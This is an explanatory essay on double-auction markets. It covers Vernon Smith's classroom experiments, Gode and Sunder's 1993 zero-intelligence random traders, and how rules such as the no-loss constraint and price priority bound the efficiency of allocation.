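# Markets of random traders and whether a coherent whole needs rational parts

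## How a double auction works and how its results are scored

An optimizer picks whichever of its available options scores highest by some measure. Must a system that behaves like a single optimizer be made of parts that optimize? Markets are a good place to look for an answer, because a market is made up of separate traders and economists can score exactly how well it has done as a whole.

The market discussed here is the double auction, in which buyers and sellers both name prices. In a shop only the seller does, and in most art auctions only the buyers do. Most centralized financial markets are double auctions. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026), a study of markets in which language models trade, gives the New York Stock Exchange, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange and the European Power Exchange as examples.

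### Values, costs and quotes

In the laboratory version, everyone trades identical units of a single good. A buyer's value is what a unit is worth to her. A seller's cost is the least he must receive to break even, and he bears it only if he sells. Both numbers are private, so no trader can work out total supply or demand. If a buyer with a value of 100 pays 60 to a seller with a cost of 45, she gains 40 and he gains 15.

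A bid is an offer to buy at a stated price, and an ask is an offer to sell at one. In a continuous double auction, traders can post either at any time, and a trade happens as soon as a bid equals or exceeds an ask. Suppose the best bid so far is 40 and the best ask is 75. A new bid of 55 would become the best bid. A new bid of 80 would produce a trade at 75, the price of the standing ask. Many versions would reject a new bid of 35 because it is below the best bid. The same rules apply in reverse to asks. After a trade, the buyer and seller drop out or move on to their next unit.

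A call market collects bids and asks, then matches them all at once, the highest bids with the lowest asks. In a continuous market, an early trade stands even if a better partner for one side turns up a second later, whereas a call market would have collected both partners' offers before matching any.

### A market of eight traders

In an example market, four buyers value a unit at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers have costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. Each trader can trade one unit.

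The surplus of a trade is the buyer's value v minus the seller's cost c. It does not depend on the price, because at price p the buyer gains v − p and the seller gains p − c, which add up to v − c. If the buyer with value 100 buys from the seller with cost 30, they create a surplus of 70 whether the price is 35 or 95, and the price determines only how they split it. The surplus of the whole market is the sum over all trades, so it depends on which buyers and which sellers trade, not on who trades with whom.

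Pairing the buyers, from the highest value down, with the sellers, from the lowest cost up, shows the largest possible surplus. The pairs are worth 70, 45, 5 and −35. The fourth trade would reduce the total, so the best outcome is the first three trades, with a surplus of 120. Economists call the six people who trade in that outcome intramarginal and the other two, the buyer with a value of 50 and the seller with a cost of 85, extramarginal. Allocative efficiency is the surplus the traders achieve divided by the largest possible surplus.

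Competitive equilibrium is the price and quantity at which supply equals demand. At a price of 60, three buyers want a unit but only two sellers will sell one. At 80, there are two willing buyers and three willing sellers. At any price between 65 and 70, there are three of each, and these six are the intramarginal traders. If they all traded at such a price, efficiency would be 100 percent.

That outcome is not guaranteed. Suppose the buyer at 50 bids 48 early and the seller at 45 accepts. Both are better off. The buyer at 100 then buys from the seller at 65, and the buyer at 90 from the seller at 30. That leaves the buyer at 70 and the seller at 85, and no price suits them both. Nobody has lost money in the three trades, but the surplus is (100 + 90 + 50) − (30 + 45 + 65) = 100, and efficiency is 83 percent. The shortfall comes from displacement, in which an extramarginal trader takes the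 place of an intramarginal one. Shyam Sunder (2022), in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, gives the general formula for the loss, which is the difference between the two buyers' values, here 70 − 50 = 20, or between the two sellers' costs if a seller is displaced. Resale would recover the loss, since the buyer at 50 could sell the unit to the buyer at 70 at a profit. Outside the laboratory, though, transaction costs often hinder resale, and experimenters reflect this by forbidding it.

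Sunder lists displacement as one of three sources of inefficiency, along with trades that lose money and profitable trades that never take place. The three compare as follows in the eight-trader market.

| Who trades | Surplus | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The three best buyers and three cheapest sellers | 120 | 100% |
| The same, but the buyer at 70 and the seller at 65 fail to agree | 115 | 96% |
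| The buyer at 50 displaces the buyer at 70 | 100 | 83% |
| All eight | 85 | 71% |

The last row can come about in two ways. The buyer at 50 and the seller at 85 might trade with each other, so that at least one of them takes a loss. Or the pairs might be 100 with 85, 90 with 65, 70 with 45 and 50 with 30, so that every trade is profitable. The surplus is 85 either way. A market can therefore make too many trades and waste much of the possible surplus, even when no one trades at a loss.

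### Smith's classroom markets

In 1945, Friedrich Hayek asked how a market could reach an efficient allocation when each person in it holds only a small part of the relevant information. The textbook account was of little help because it relies on an auctioneer, imagined by the nineteenth-century economist Léon Walras, who calls out prices until supply equals demand and only then lets anyone trade. Hardly any real market has one. In 1948, Edward Chamberlin ran an experiment in which buyers and sellers walked around a room and bargained in pairs. According to Gjerstad and Shachat's *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, prices were volatile and the traders captured only part of the surplus.

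The economist Vernon Smith (1962), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, made two changes. Traders called their bids and asks out to the whole room, and they played the same market several times, with fresh units in each period, so that they could learn from earlier periods. Most of them were undergraduates. Each got a card with a private number, a value for buyers and a cost for sellers, and was told to think of the gap between that number and the price as pure profit. Smith paid no money in most of the experiments, but his instructions included a no-loss rule: buyers were not to pay more than the number on their card, and sellers were under no condition to accept less than theirs.

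In Smith's first test, 11 buyers and 11 sellers held cards marked from $0.75 to $3.25 in 25-cent steps. The predicted equilibrium was six trades at $2.00. Smith measured the scatter of prices as their standard deviation around the predicted price, as a percentage of that price. In the first period the group made five trades at an average of $1.80, with a scatter of 11.8 percent. By the third period the average had risen to $2.02 and the scatter had fallen to 5.2 percent. The group made seven trades in the fourth period, one more than predicted. In the fifth and last period it made six, at an average of $2.03, with a scatter of 3.5 percent.

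Smith pointed out that the rules would have allowed every buyer to trade with the seller who held the same number, the $3.25 buyer with the $3.25 seller and so on down. That would have made 11 trades and a total surplus of zero. Instead, the six trades in the fifth period involved no extramarginal traders, so the group captured the entire $7.50 available.

In some tests, prices did not settle at equilibrium. In the fourth, every seller had the same cost, $3.10, which made that the equilibrium price. Prices settled about 20 cents above it and stayed there even after Smith handed out new cards that lowered demand. He later repeated the design with real money, paying traders their profits plus, apparently, five cents for making a trade, and by the third period every trade was at $3.10. In the eighth test, only sellers could call out prices. That market showed the weakest pull towards equilibrium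 of the ten, and after the first period prices stayed mostly below it, which benefited the buyers. So Smith already had some evidence that incentives and trading rules both affect prices.

The main result has held up very well. In *Competitive Market Behavior*, Ikica and colleagues (2023) ran 104 continuous double auctions with more than 1,700 people and found that the markets converged to equilibrium after a handful of periods. Early prices were usually below equilibrium, partly because buyers bargained more aggressively than sellers at first.

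The usual explanation for why a double auction works is that traders want profit and learn how to get it. Smith thought that a trader compares the latest price with the number on his own card and bargains harder the less profit that price would leave him. His seventh test fits this account. Low-cost sellers first sold cheaply, then saw others get much more and held out for higher prices. The average price rose from $2.12 to $3.34 over six periods, against a prediction of $3.40. As Sunder notes, economics courses also derive equilibrium from individuals who maximize, and experimenters routinely pay people by results to make sure they try to maximize.

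All of Smith's traders were people with some interest in doing well. His experiments show that a market of profit-seekers can reach the equilibrium, but not how much that result depends on profit-seeking, because there was no market without it for comparison. Nobody built one of the relevant kind until 1993, when Dhananjay Gode and Sunder filled a market with random traders.

### Efficiency, stable prices and a single objective

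"The market works" can mean at least three things, and the arguments over random traders go wrong when people slide from one to another.

An allocation is efficient when the right people end up trading, which puts almost no limit on prices. In the eight-trader market, if the buyer at 100 pays 95 to the seller at 65, the buyer at 70 pays 50 to the seller at 45, and the buyer at 90 pays 35 to the seller at 30, the surplus is 120 and efficiency is 100 percent, even though prices range from 35 to 95. Gjerstad and Shachat therefore treat efficiency and price convergence as separate claims, each needing its own evidence.

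A stable price doesn't guarantee efficiency either. If custom fixed the price at 48, all four buyers would want a unit but only two sellers would supply one. If the buyers with values of 100 and 50 happened to be first in line, the surplus would be 75, or 62.5 percent of the maximum, and this could happen every day at the same price. A stable price also isn't necessarily the equilibrium price, as Smith's fourth test showed. Some surplus can be lost even when the price is close to equilibrium. In the fourth period of Smith's first test, the average price was $2.03, but one extramarginal buyer and one extramarginal seller traded. The closest such pair had a value of $1.75 and a cost of $2.25, so the group lost at least 50 cents of the $7.50 available.

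The third claim is that the market's behavior fits one fixed objective, as if a single agent were choosing. There is a piece of mathematics that makes this tempting. Smith defined "virtual rent" as the total profit that traders would make at a given price if everyone who wanted to trade at it could do so:

For a price p, R(p) is the sum of (v − p) over buyers whose value v is above p, plus the sum of (p − c) over sellers whose cost c is below p.

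If the price rises by a small amount, every willing seller gains that amount and every willing buyer loses it. So as the price rises, R falls while willing buyers outnumber willing sellers and rises once sellers outnumber buyers. It is lowest where supply equals demand. In the eight-trader market, R is 125 at a price of 60, 120 between 65 and 70, and 130 at 80. The minimum of 120 is also the largest surplus the traders can actually get. One can therefore describe competitive equilibrium as the solution to a minimization problem, much as physicists describe the currents in an electrical circuit as those that produce the least heat.

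Economists disagreed about what to make of such descriptions. Paul Samuelson, who had found a related quantity that equilibrium maximizes, called it artificial because no trader knows or cares about it. Smith thought his own version meant more, since in an efficient market no one needs to be paid more than it takes to get the trades done. But even on Smith's reading, this is a fact about the equilibrium for one set of values and costs, and any single outcome is the best by some measure. To conclude that a system has a fixed objective, we would need to see the same measure account for its choices in many different situations, which a high efficiency score in one market does not show.

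## The 1993 experiment with random traders

The comparison that Smith lacked came out of a business-school course on program trading, in which computers place the orders. The press had blamed program trading for the stock market crash of 1987. Sunder recalls that he was skeptical, because programs that imitated human traders ought to produce the same results, only faster. He designed the course at Carnegie Mellon University to learn more, and he and Gode extended laboratory software so that people and programs could trade in the same market.

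In 1989, the students, mostly MBAs, first traded by hand, six as buyers and six as sellers. The theoretical equilibrium price was between $82 and $86, and prices quickly settled in the low eighties. Each student then wrote a trading strategy as a program. The programs had little in common with one another or with the way the students had traded by hand. When 12 of the programs traded together, prices started near $100, the middle of the permitted range, and soon moved to the equilibrium range, though they remained volatile.

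The students wanted to compete against a program written by their teacher, so Gode and Sunder wrote one line of code that made each seller ask a random price between its cost and $200 and each buyer bid a random price between zero and its value. In a market of 12 copies of this program, prices varied more than in either of the earlier markets but still came close to equilibrium. Efficiency was about 99 percent, nearly the same as when the students traded by hand.

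Gode and Sunder were convinced that they had a software bug. They spent months checking their programs, parameters and data. They found many bugs, but fixing them did not change the result. They then solved some simple cases mathematically, which persuaded them that the simulations were not ridiculous. At a conference at the University of Arizona, they heard the objection that the result might be an artifact of the supply and demand they had chosen, so they ran more simulations.

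Economists had used random choice before. In 1962, Gary Becker showed that consumers who choose at random from what they can afford will still, on average, buy less of a good when its price rises. But Becker assumed a Walrasian auctioneer and did not study trading rules. Gode and Sunder put traders who choose at random into Smith's double auction.

### Three kinds of trader

*Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) reported an experiment that compared three kinds of trader under five sets of supply and demand. Graduate business students traded in one treatment and random programs in the other two. According to Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, every session had six buyers and six sellers, although one of the student sessions seems to have had a seventh buyer.

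The market was a continuous double auction. Each quote was for one unit, and each trade was priced at the earlier of the two quotes. A trade cancelled all other open quotes, and bidding began again. Traders could have several units each but had to trade them in order, with buyers buying their most valuable unit first and sellers selling their cheapest first. Double auctions don't normally have this rule, and Duffy (2004), in *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments*, thinks it was quite important to the results.

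A trading period lasted four minutes for the students and 30 seconds for the programs. Students could quote whenever they liked, while the computer picked programs at random to quote. The two programs were as follows:

- An unconstrained random trader, or ZI-U, quotes any whole number from 1 to 200 with equal probability, whatever its value or cost.
- A constrained random trader, or ZI-C, also quotes a whole number at random, but from 1 up to its value if it is a buyer, and from its cost up to 200 if it is a seller.

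"ZI" stands for zero intelligence. Neither program stores past prices, learns or tries to make a profit, and Gode and Sunder did not present them as models of human behavior. The programs differ only in the no-loss rule, which Gode and Sunder called a budget constraint. For a trader with several units, the limit is the value or cost of the unit it is currently trying to trade, so a ZI-C buyer's range of possible bids shrinks as it buys more units.

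The ceiling of 200 is arbitrary, and it makes many of the sellers' quotes useless. In the eight-trader market of the previous section, no ZI-C buyer can bid more than 100. A ZI-C seller with a cost of 30 picks from the 171 whole numbers from 30 to 200, and 100 of these are above 100, so no buyer can accept about 58 percent of its asks. Cliff (2022), in *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders*, warns that with a much higher ceiling, a seller can take a long time to produce a plausible ask.

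### One round of quotes

Suppose the computer picks four of the market's eight traders in turn, and their random draws fall about 60, 40, 80 and 20 percent of the way up the range each program allows.

| Trader picked | ZI-U quote | What happens | ZI-C quote | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, value 70 | Bids 120 | Best bid | Bids 42 | Best bid |
| Seller, cost 85 | Asks 80 | Trade at 120 | Asks 131 | Best ask |
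| Buyer, value 100 | Bids 160 | Best bid | Bids 80 | New best bid |
| Seller, cost 30 | Asks 40 | Trade at 160 | Asks 64 | Trade at 80 |

The ZI-U programs make two trades. In the first, the buyer loses 50 and the seller gains 35, so the trade destroys 15 of surplus. In the second, the buyer loses 60 but the seller gains 130, for a surplus of 70, the most any pair in this market can produce. A trader can therefore lose heavily without reducing efficiency, because the loss is someone else's gain. A trade destroys surplus only when the seller's cost is higher than the buyer's value.

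The ZI-C programs make one trade, which also has a surplus of 70, with 20 going to the buyer and 50 to the seller. The bid of 42 and the ask of 131 then lapse, and the six remaining traders start again. They cannot repeat the ZI-U programs' first trade, because the buyer at 70 cannot bid above 70 and the seller at 85 cannot ask below 85. The no-loss rule prevents every trade that destroys surplus, along with trades like the one at 160, which only move money from one trader to another.

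### Efficiency

Duffy gives the average efficiency for each kind of trader.

| Traders | Mean efficiency | Share of surplus lost |
|---|---|---|
| ZI-U programs | 78.3% | 21.7% |
| ZI-C programs | 98.7% | 1.3% |
| Students | 97.6% | 2.4% |

The no-loss rule raised average efficiency by 20.4 percentage points. Replacing the ZI-C programs with students lowered it by 1.1 points, a difference too small to conclude much from.

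ZI-U programs captured an average of 78.3 percent of the surplus over five markets, which is lower than short accounts of the experiment tend to suggest. Those accounts say that ZI-C programs and people both reached about 99 percent, and that ZI-U programs reached about 90 percent or somewhat less. If one ZI-U market reached 90 percent, the other four averaged about 75, and if two did, the other three averaged about 70. So in some markets, the unconstrained programs must have wasted about a quarter of the surplus or more.

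ZI-U's efficiency varies with the market. Its quotes don't depend on values or costs, so if there are as many units wanted as for sale and the period is long enough, all of them will trade. Efficiency then depends entirely on how much is lost by trading the extramarginal units. It would be 71 percent in the eight-trader market and zero in Smith's first test. The 78.3 percent figure and the 20-point benefit of the no-loss rule therefore reflect the five markets as much as the programs. In Smith's market, the same rule could have made a difference of nearly 100 points.

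### Prices and profits

Gode and Sunder charted one of the markets over six periods. Its equilibrium price was 80 and its equilibrium quantity was 24 units. ZI-U prices were extremely volatile and, according to Duffy, showed no sign of converging. ZI-C prices stayed near 80 and moved closer to it during each period. They were more erratic than the students' prices, but Sunder notes that the no-loss rule accounts for much of the difference between the ZI-U and student charts.

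The ZI-C programs, however, carried nothing over from one period to the next, so any narrowing of prices had to start again each time, whereas Smith's traders had improved across periods. Gjerstad and Shachat deny that prices in the ZI-C markets converged at all.

Gode and Sunder also compared what each trader earned with what theory predicted. Their measure, profit dispersion, is

√( Σ (aᵢ − πᵢ)² / n ),

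where aᵢ is the actual profit of trader i, πᵢ is the profit that trader would make if everyone traded at the equilibrium price, and n is the number of traders. It is zero if everyone earns exactly the equilibrium profit, and because of the squares, a few large deviations count for more than many small ones.

Profit dispersion can differ a great deal between markets with the same efficiency. In the eight-trader market, with 68 taken as the equilibrium price, efficiency is 100 percent and profit dispersion is zero if the six intramarginal traders all trade at 68. Efficiency was also 100 percent in the earlier example, where the same six people traded at 95, 50 and 35, but their profits differed from the equilibrium profits. The buyer at 100 paid 95 and earned 5 instead of 32. The buyer at 90 paid 35 and earned 55 instead of 22, which left the seller at 30 with 5 instead of 38. The squared deviations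 for all eight traders add up to 4,284, which gives a profit dispersion of √(4,284 / 8), or about 23.

The students did better than the programs on this measure. Ladley reports that dispersion was significantly higher with ZI-U than with either ZI-C or students, and Cliff adds that ZI-C did worse than the students. The students' dispersion also showed a weak tendency to fall from one period to the next, while the programs' did not. This suggested that the difference came from memory or strategy, since only the students had them. So the students' advantage over random traders affected how the surplus was divided but hardly changed its total.

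### What Gode and Sunder concluded

The paper became one of the best known in its field. According to Gjerstad and Shachat, it had 569 citations in the Social Sciences Citation Index by April 2021, and only two of the 42 papers that the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 1993 had more.

Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from the structure of the market, regardless of the traders' motivation, intelligence or learning. They called the "market discipline imposed on traders" the primary cause of high efficiency, and thought it also played an important part in bringing prices to equilibrium. They put the effect of human motivation and cognitive ability at "second-order magnitude at best." They suggested that Adam Smith's invisible hand might be more powerful than people had thought, since it could produce "aggregate rationality" even from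 irrational individuals.

These claims rest on two different comparisons. The claim about market discipline relies on comparing ZI-U with ZI-C. The programs are identical except for the no-loss rule, so the rule must be responsible for the 20-point difference in efficiency and the steadier prices. But the comparison supports a conclusion about the structure of the market only if the no-loss rule is part of that structure. Gjerstad and Shachat dispute this and regard the rule as a restriction on how traders behave.

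The claim about learning, intelligence and profit motivation relies on comparing ZI-C with the students. This comparison is less clean, because people differ from ZI-C programs in many ways and the students had eight times as long to trade. These differences hardly matter to whether those traits are necessary, because the programs had no memory or goal and still got 98.7 percent of the surplus. A market can therefore be highly efficient without learning or the pursuit of profit, at least under these rules and with these values and costs.

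It is harder to show that human abilities have only a second-order effect. The ZI-C programs captured 98.7 percent of the surplus, so even perfect traders could have done only 1.3 points better. With so little room for improvement, the experiment cannot measure how much intelligence would help in a market where random traders did badly. The students' market and the programs' market may also have been efficient for different reasons. The students may have reached 97.6 percent by watching prices and bargaining for profit, as Smith supposed, even though random quotes would have done just as well.

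"Aggregate rationality" is also a strong term for the result, because a high efficiency score does not show that a market has a fixed objective.

All three treatments used the same continuous double auction. The experiment could therefore isolate the effect of the no-loss rule, but not the effects of the other rules, such as the priority of higher bids over lower ones or the chance to quote again after a failed bid. Gode and Sunder later studied those other rules by keeping the traders random and changing the rules of the market.

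## How market rules turn random quotes into efficient trades

The 1993 experiment showed that random traders could be efficient, but not why. Gode and Sunder offered an explanation in two theory papers. In a 1993 book chapter, they worked out the lowest efficiency such a market could have. *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient?* (1997) traced high efficiency to rules observable from outside the market, provided traders follow them.

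### Losses that random traders avoid

Random traders with a no-loss rule and enough time avoid both trades that lose money and profitable trades that never happen. Only displacement remains.

Trades that lose money can do the most damage, because nothing limits the size of the loss. If an official decided who traded in the eight-trader market and chose only the buyer at 50 and the seller at 85, the surplus would be −35. Sunder points out that the freedom to refuse a trade is not enough to prevent this, because a buyer also has to know not to pay more than the unit is worth to her. He therefore assumes that traders are free to refuse and have the judgment to avoid losses. For random programs, the no-loss rule replaces that judgment, though it is open to dispute whether it then counts as a market rule.

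A trade also needs a bid at least as high as the ask. Put the two rules together, and every trade must satisfy

value ≥ bid ≥ ask ≥ cost.

The no-loss rule stops buyers from bidding above their value and sellers from asking below their cost. The matching rule allows a trade only when the bid is at least as high as the ask. Together, these rules ensure that the buyer's value is never below the seller's cost, so no trade can reduce total surplus.

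Profitable trades can still fail to happen, because random quotes are often too far apart. Suppose the buyer at 70 and the seller at 65 are the only two left who could profit from trading. About 7 percent of the buyer's bids are 65 or higher, and with a ceiling of 200, about 4 percent of the seller's asks are 70 or lower. But both can keep quoting, and Gode and Sunder (2003) note in *Double Auction Dynamics* that with enough time, their random programs always complete every profitable trade.

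More trading time does not prevent displacement. In one example, a seller has a cost of $7 and two buyers value the unit at $19 and $13. If the seller trades with the $19 buyer, the surplus is $12. If the $13 buyer displaces the other by trading first, the surplus is $6 and efficiency is 50 percent. Trading then ends because there is nothing left to sell. A random market's long-run efficiency therefore depends on how often displacement happens and how much surplus is lost each time.

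### How random bids sort buyers

A ZI-C program does not try to outbid anyone, but its range of bids depends on its value. In the eight-trader market, the buyer at 100 bids above 50 half the time, and the buyer at 50 cannot match that. The other half of the time, both bids fall between 0 and 50 and each is equally likely to be the higher. So the buyer at 50 outbids the buyer at 100 one time in four. In general, a buyer with a low value w outbids a buyer with a higher value v with probability

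w / 2v.

Two ZI-U programs are equally likely to outbid each other, whatever their values. Besides preventing losses, the no-loss rule therefore makes a high bid a sign of a high value. Price priority, the rule that higher bids come before lower ones, is useful only because of that link. Among ZI-U programs, it would just favor whichever program drew the larger number.

In the market with buyers at $19 and $13, the formula gives the buyer at $13 a 34 percent chance of making the higher bid. That buyer's chance of getting the unit falls to 30 percent if the seller, whose cost is $7, refuses any lower bid and both buyers bid again whenever neither reaches $7. It falls because more than half of that buyer's possible bids are below $7, compared with 37 percent for the buyer at $19. Displacing the buyer at $19 wastes half the surplus, so expected efficiency is about 85 percent.

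In a continuous double auction, asks do more of this filtering. The table shows how likely each buyer in the eight-trader market is to reach an ask of 40 or 60 with a single random bid.

| Buyer's value | Reaches an ask of 40 | Reaches an ask of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 40% |
| 90 | 56% | 33% |
| 70 | 43% | 14% |
| 50 | 20% | 0% |

If an ask of 40 stands until someone meets it, and the computer picks the four buyers equally often, the buyer who values the unit at 50 gets it about 11 percent of the time. A lottery among the four would give that buyer a 25 percent chance. If the ask were 60, that buyer could not buy the unit.

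Sellers sort in the same way, but the arbitrary ceiling on asks affects how often one undercuts another. With a ceiling of 200, the seller at 85 undercuts the seller at 30 about 34 percent of the time. With a ceiling of 1,000, the figure would be 47 percent, but the additional asks would be too high to cause displacement. This fits Gode and Sunder's later simulations, in which raising the ceiling pushed prices up slightly and had a negligible effect on efficiency.

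### The worst case in a sealed-bid auction

A simpler market, in which only buyers quote, shows how much damage displacement can do. A single seller has one unit, which costs nothing to supply. The seller collects one sealed bid from each buyer and sells to the highest bidder. One buyer values the unit at 1 and is equally likely to bid anything between 0 and 1. The n other buyers all value it at a lower amount b and bid at random between 0 and b.

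If n is very large, at least one of the others will almost certainly bid close to b. The buyer at 1 then loses the unit whenever its own bid is below b, which happens with probability b. Each time, the market loses 1 − b of surplus. The expected loss is therefore

b(1 − b) = 1/4 − (b − 1/2)².

The squared term cannot be negative, so the loss is at most one quarter, and it equals one quarter only when b is one half. The largest possible surplus is 1, so expected efficiency is at least 75 percent.

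| Value of the other buyers (b) | Chance of displacement | Surplus lost if it happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 70% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 30% | 21% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 10% | 9% |

When another buyer takes the unit from the buyer who values it at 1, the loss is usually small. Buyers who value the unit far less would waste most of its value, but they cannot bid enough to win it often. The unit is more likely to go to a buyer who values it at nearly 1, which loses little value.

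Sunder notes that this trade-off exists only at the level of the market. A person bidding in an auction might weigh the extra profit from a lower bid against the greater risk of being outbid. A random program doesn't weigh the two, yet across the market, larger losses are still less likely.

With fewer rivals, the worst case is milder. The highest of n random bids between 0 and b averages bn/(n + 1), and the chance that the buyer at 1 bids below any given level is equal to that level. So the expected loss is

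n/(n + 1) × b(1 − b).

With one rival, it is at most 12.5 percent. With four, it is at most 20 percent.

In a lottery, by contrast, each buyer has the same chance of getting the unit, so the chance of displacement is n/(n + 1) whatever the buyers' values, and the expected loss is n/(n + 1) × (1 − b). If there are many rivals and they hardly value the unit, nearly all the surplus is lost. Selling to the highest bidder multiplies the lottery's expected loss by b, so it helps most where displacement would lose the most surplus. This raises the guaranteed minimum efficiency from zero to 75 percent.

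The bound holds for any value of b, but not for every way of bidding. Suppose the buyer who values the good at 1 always bids 0.05. This obeys the no-loss rule, but many random bidders who each value the good at 0.1 would outbid that buyer nearly every time, and efficiency would fall to about 10 percent. So besides forbidding losses, the market needs bids that rise with values, at least on average. Uniform random bids meet this condition, but a very stubborn bargainer's bids may not.

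### Adding sellers' asks

The 1993 chapter extends the model to a market in which sellers quote too. As Sunder describes it, one buyer values a unit at 1 and one seller can supply it at a cost of 0. An unlimited number of other buyers value a unit at β, and an unlimited number of other sellers can supply one at a cost of 1 − α, where α and β are between 0 and 1. Once everyone has submitted a quote, the market compares the highest bid with the lowest ask, and a trade follows if they cross. Gode and Sunder called this a synchronized double auction and used it because it was easier to analyze than the continuous market in their experiment.

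If α and β are both 0, the additional buyers have no use for the unit and the additional sellers cannot supply one for less than 1, so they do no harm and expected efficiency is 100 percent. It is also 100 percent if α and β total more than 1. The additional buyers then value a unit at more than it costs the additional sellers, so trades between them add to the surplus and they no longer count as extramarginal. Between these extremes, expected efficiency is lower but never falls below about 81 percent. That minimum assumes unlimited extramarginal traders and further rounds of quotes when the first ones fail to cross. With fewer extramarginal traders, the minimum is higher.

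Asks help because they add a condition that a bad trade must meet. In a sealed-bid auction, an extramarginal buyer only has to outbid the buyer with value 1. In a double auction, the low-cost seller's ask must also be below the extramarginal buyer's bid. Suppose the best extramarginal bid is 0.5, and the buyer with value 1 and the seller with cost 0 each quote at random between 0 and 1. The chance that the extramarginal buyer takes the unit in a given round is one half if only the bids matter, and one quarter if the ask must also be low enough. The bound improves by much less than this difference suggests, because everyone quotes again when no quotes cross, which gives the extramarginal buyer another chance. In a double auction, an extramarginal seller can also displace the low-cost seller.

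### Which rules matter most

The models quantify only some of the rules. The table lists the rules roughly in Sunder's order of importance.

| Rule | How it reduces displacement | Lowest expected efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Binding quotes and price priority | Buyers with low values usually lose to higher bids | Rises from 0 to 75% |
| Two-sided quoting | A bad trade also needs a low enough ask | Rises from 75% to 81% |
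| Collecting quotes before matching | Good quotes have time to arrive | Both figures above already assume it |
| Public quotes | Intramarginal traders can beat a rival's quote sooner | No separate figure |

Binding quotes and price priority share a row because each depends on the other. If traders did not have to honor their quotes, the buyer whose value is 50 could bid 95 to get to the front and then refuse to pay more than 50. A high bid would no longer indicate a high value, so giving it priority would achieve nothing.

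Price priority also depends on the market collecting bids first. If a seller accepts the first bid to arrive, there is no second bid to compare it with. The buyer at 1 is no more likely to be first than any of the n others, so the chance of displacement is n/(n + 1), exactly as in the lottery. The more bids the seller collects before choosing, the less likely displacement becomes. Because the effect of each rule depends on which others are already in force, the 75 points in the table can't be credited to price priority alone, and collecting quotes is more than a minor refinement.

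Public quotes are different because they only help traders who respond to them, though the response can be very simple. For example, suppose the best bid on display is 48, and each random program picks a whole number above that bid and no higher than its own value. A buyer with a value of 50 can bid only 49 or 50. A buyer with a value of 100 has 52 possible bids, and 50 of them are higher than the other buyer can go, so its next bid has a 96 percent chance of beating any bid the other buyer could make. If it ignored the display and bid anywhere from 1 to 100, the chance would be 50 percent.

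A later simulation complicates the ranking. *Institution vs. Behavior* (Sunder and Tan, 2023) tested what happens when a continuous double auction applies its rules imperfectly. Sunder and Tan used 20 random buyers and 20 random sellers with one unit each, added random errors of up to 10 or 20 percent to one or more rules, and ran each version 100 times. Errors in the no-loss rule altered the value or cost that limited a trader's quotes. Errors in price priority sometimes let a worse bid replace a better one. Errors in matching let some trades go through when the bid was below the ask and blocked others that should have happened.

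| Rule with errors | Efficiency, errors up to 10% | Efficiency, errors up to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Price priority | 96.7% | 96.3% |
| Matching | 93.8% | 91.0% |
| No-loss rule | 94.2% | 85.4% |
| No-loss rule and matching | 89.9% | 71.3% |

Price priority mattered least, despite its large role in the theory. One explanation is that errors in the other two rules break the chain from value to bid to ask to cost, which doesn't involve price priority, and so allow trades that destroy surplus. With errors of up to 20 percent, errors in these two rules reduce efficiency by 11.4 and 5.8 points separately but 25.5 points together, perhaps because a buyer who bids above value and then trades at a price above the bid can lose on both counts. Sunder and Tan describe the effects as roughly additive, which is more accurate for the smaller errors.

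The simulation shows that price priority can be imprecise without much harm, while the rules that prevent losing trades need to be applied more accurately. It does not show that a market could do without price priority. An error of 20 percent still leaves a bid of 80 well ahead of a bid of 50, and only bids that were already close can change places. In a continuous market, asks also screen out many low-value buyers before priority applies.

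Waiting to collect quotes has a drawback that the theory leaves out, since its models assume that values and costs never change and that delay does no harm. Sunder and Ladley both point out that a market that waits before matching also takes longer to discover the right price. Real exchanges have had to take this delay into account. The Taiwan Stock Exchange, which used to match orders in batches, shortened the interval from 25 seconds to 5 between 2010 and 2014, then switched to continuous trading in 2020. In the research that Aldridge (2026) surveys in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, the shorter interval had mixed effects on how efficiently the exchange priced shares but improved market quality overall. After the switch to continuous trading, prices became more efficient for small and medium-sized companies, but hardly at all for the largest.

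The Taiwanese evidence concerns how well prices reflect what traders know, not whether shares go to the traders who value them most, so it does not contradict Gode and Sunder. But waiting can also reduce the gains from trade. In a simulation of 20,000 traders who were worse off if they had to wait, Aldridge found that total welfare was 52 percent higher on a continuous exchange with public quotes than in a batch auction. The case for collecting quotes before trading is strongest when little changes during the wait.

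### Why most markets beat the bounds

Gode and Sunder's random traders captured 98.7 percent of the surplus in 1993, far above the 81 percent bound. The bounds describe the worst case for random traders, a market with only one trade worth making, unlimited rivals, and values or costs at the distance from the margin that loses the most surplus. Ordinary markets are more favorable to random traders in several ways.

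When a market has many good trades, a single displacement affects only a small part of the total. The traders most likely to be displaced are also those whose displacement reduces the total least. In the eight-trader market, the buyer at 50 outbids the buyer at 70 about 36 percent of the time and the buyer at 100 25 percent of the time. Displacing the buyer at 70 reduces the total by 20 out of a possible 120, and displacing the buyer at 100 would reduce it by 50.

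Many laboratory markets also have few extramarginal units, and the values and costs of those units are close to the equilibrium price. Gode and Sunder took one set of values and costs from an experiment that Vernon Smith and Arlington Williams ran with people. In that set, 12 units trade in equilibrium and only six are extramarginal. Even if traders exchanged every unit they could, efficiency would still be 88 percent. To allow more displacement, Gode and Sunder made another version with more extramarginal units, where efficiency would be 56 percent under the same outcome.

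In addition, some extramarginal units are not on the market when trading starts. Traders in the 1993 experiment had to trade their best unit first, so only each trader's best remaining unit could affect the quotes. In the market with an equilibrium quantity of 24, buyers were bidding for at most six units at any moment, and sellers were offering at most six. Traders could not trade their worst units until they had traded their better ones, and by then they had already captured much of the surplus. This supports Duffy's view that the rule about trading order mattered. When Gode and Sunder instead gave each trader a single unit, every untraded unit could affect the market from the start.

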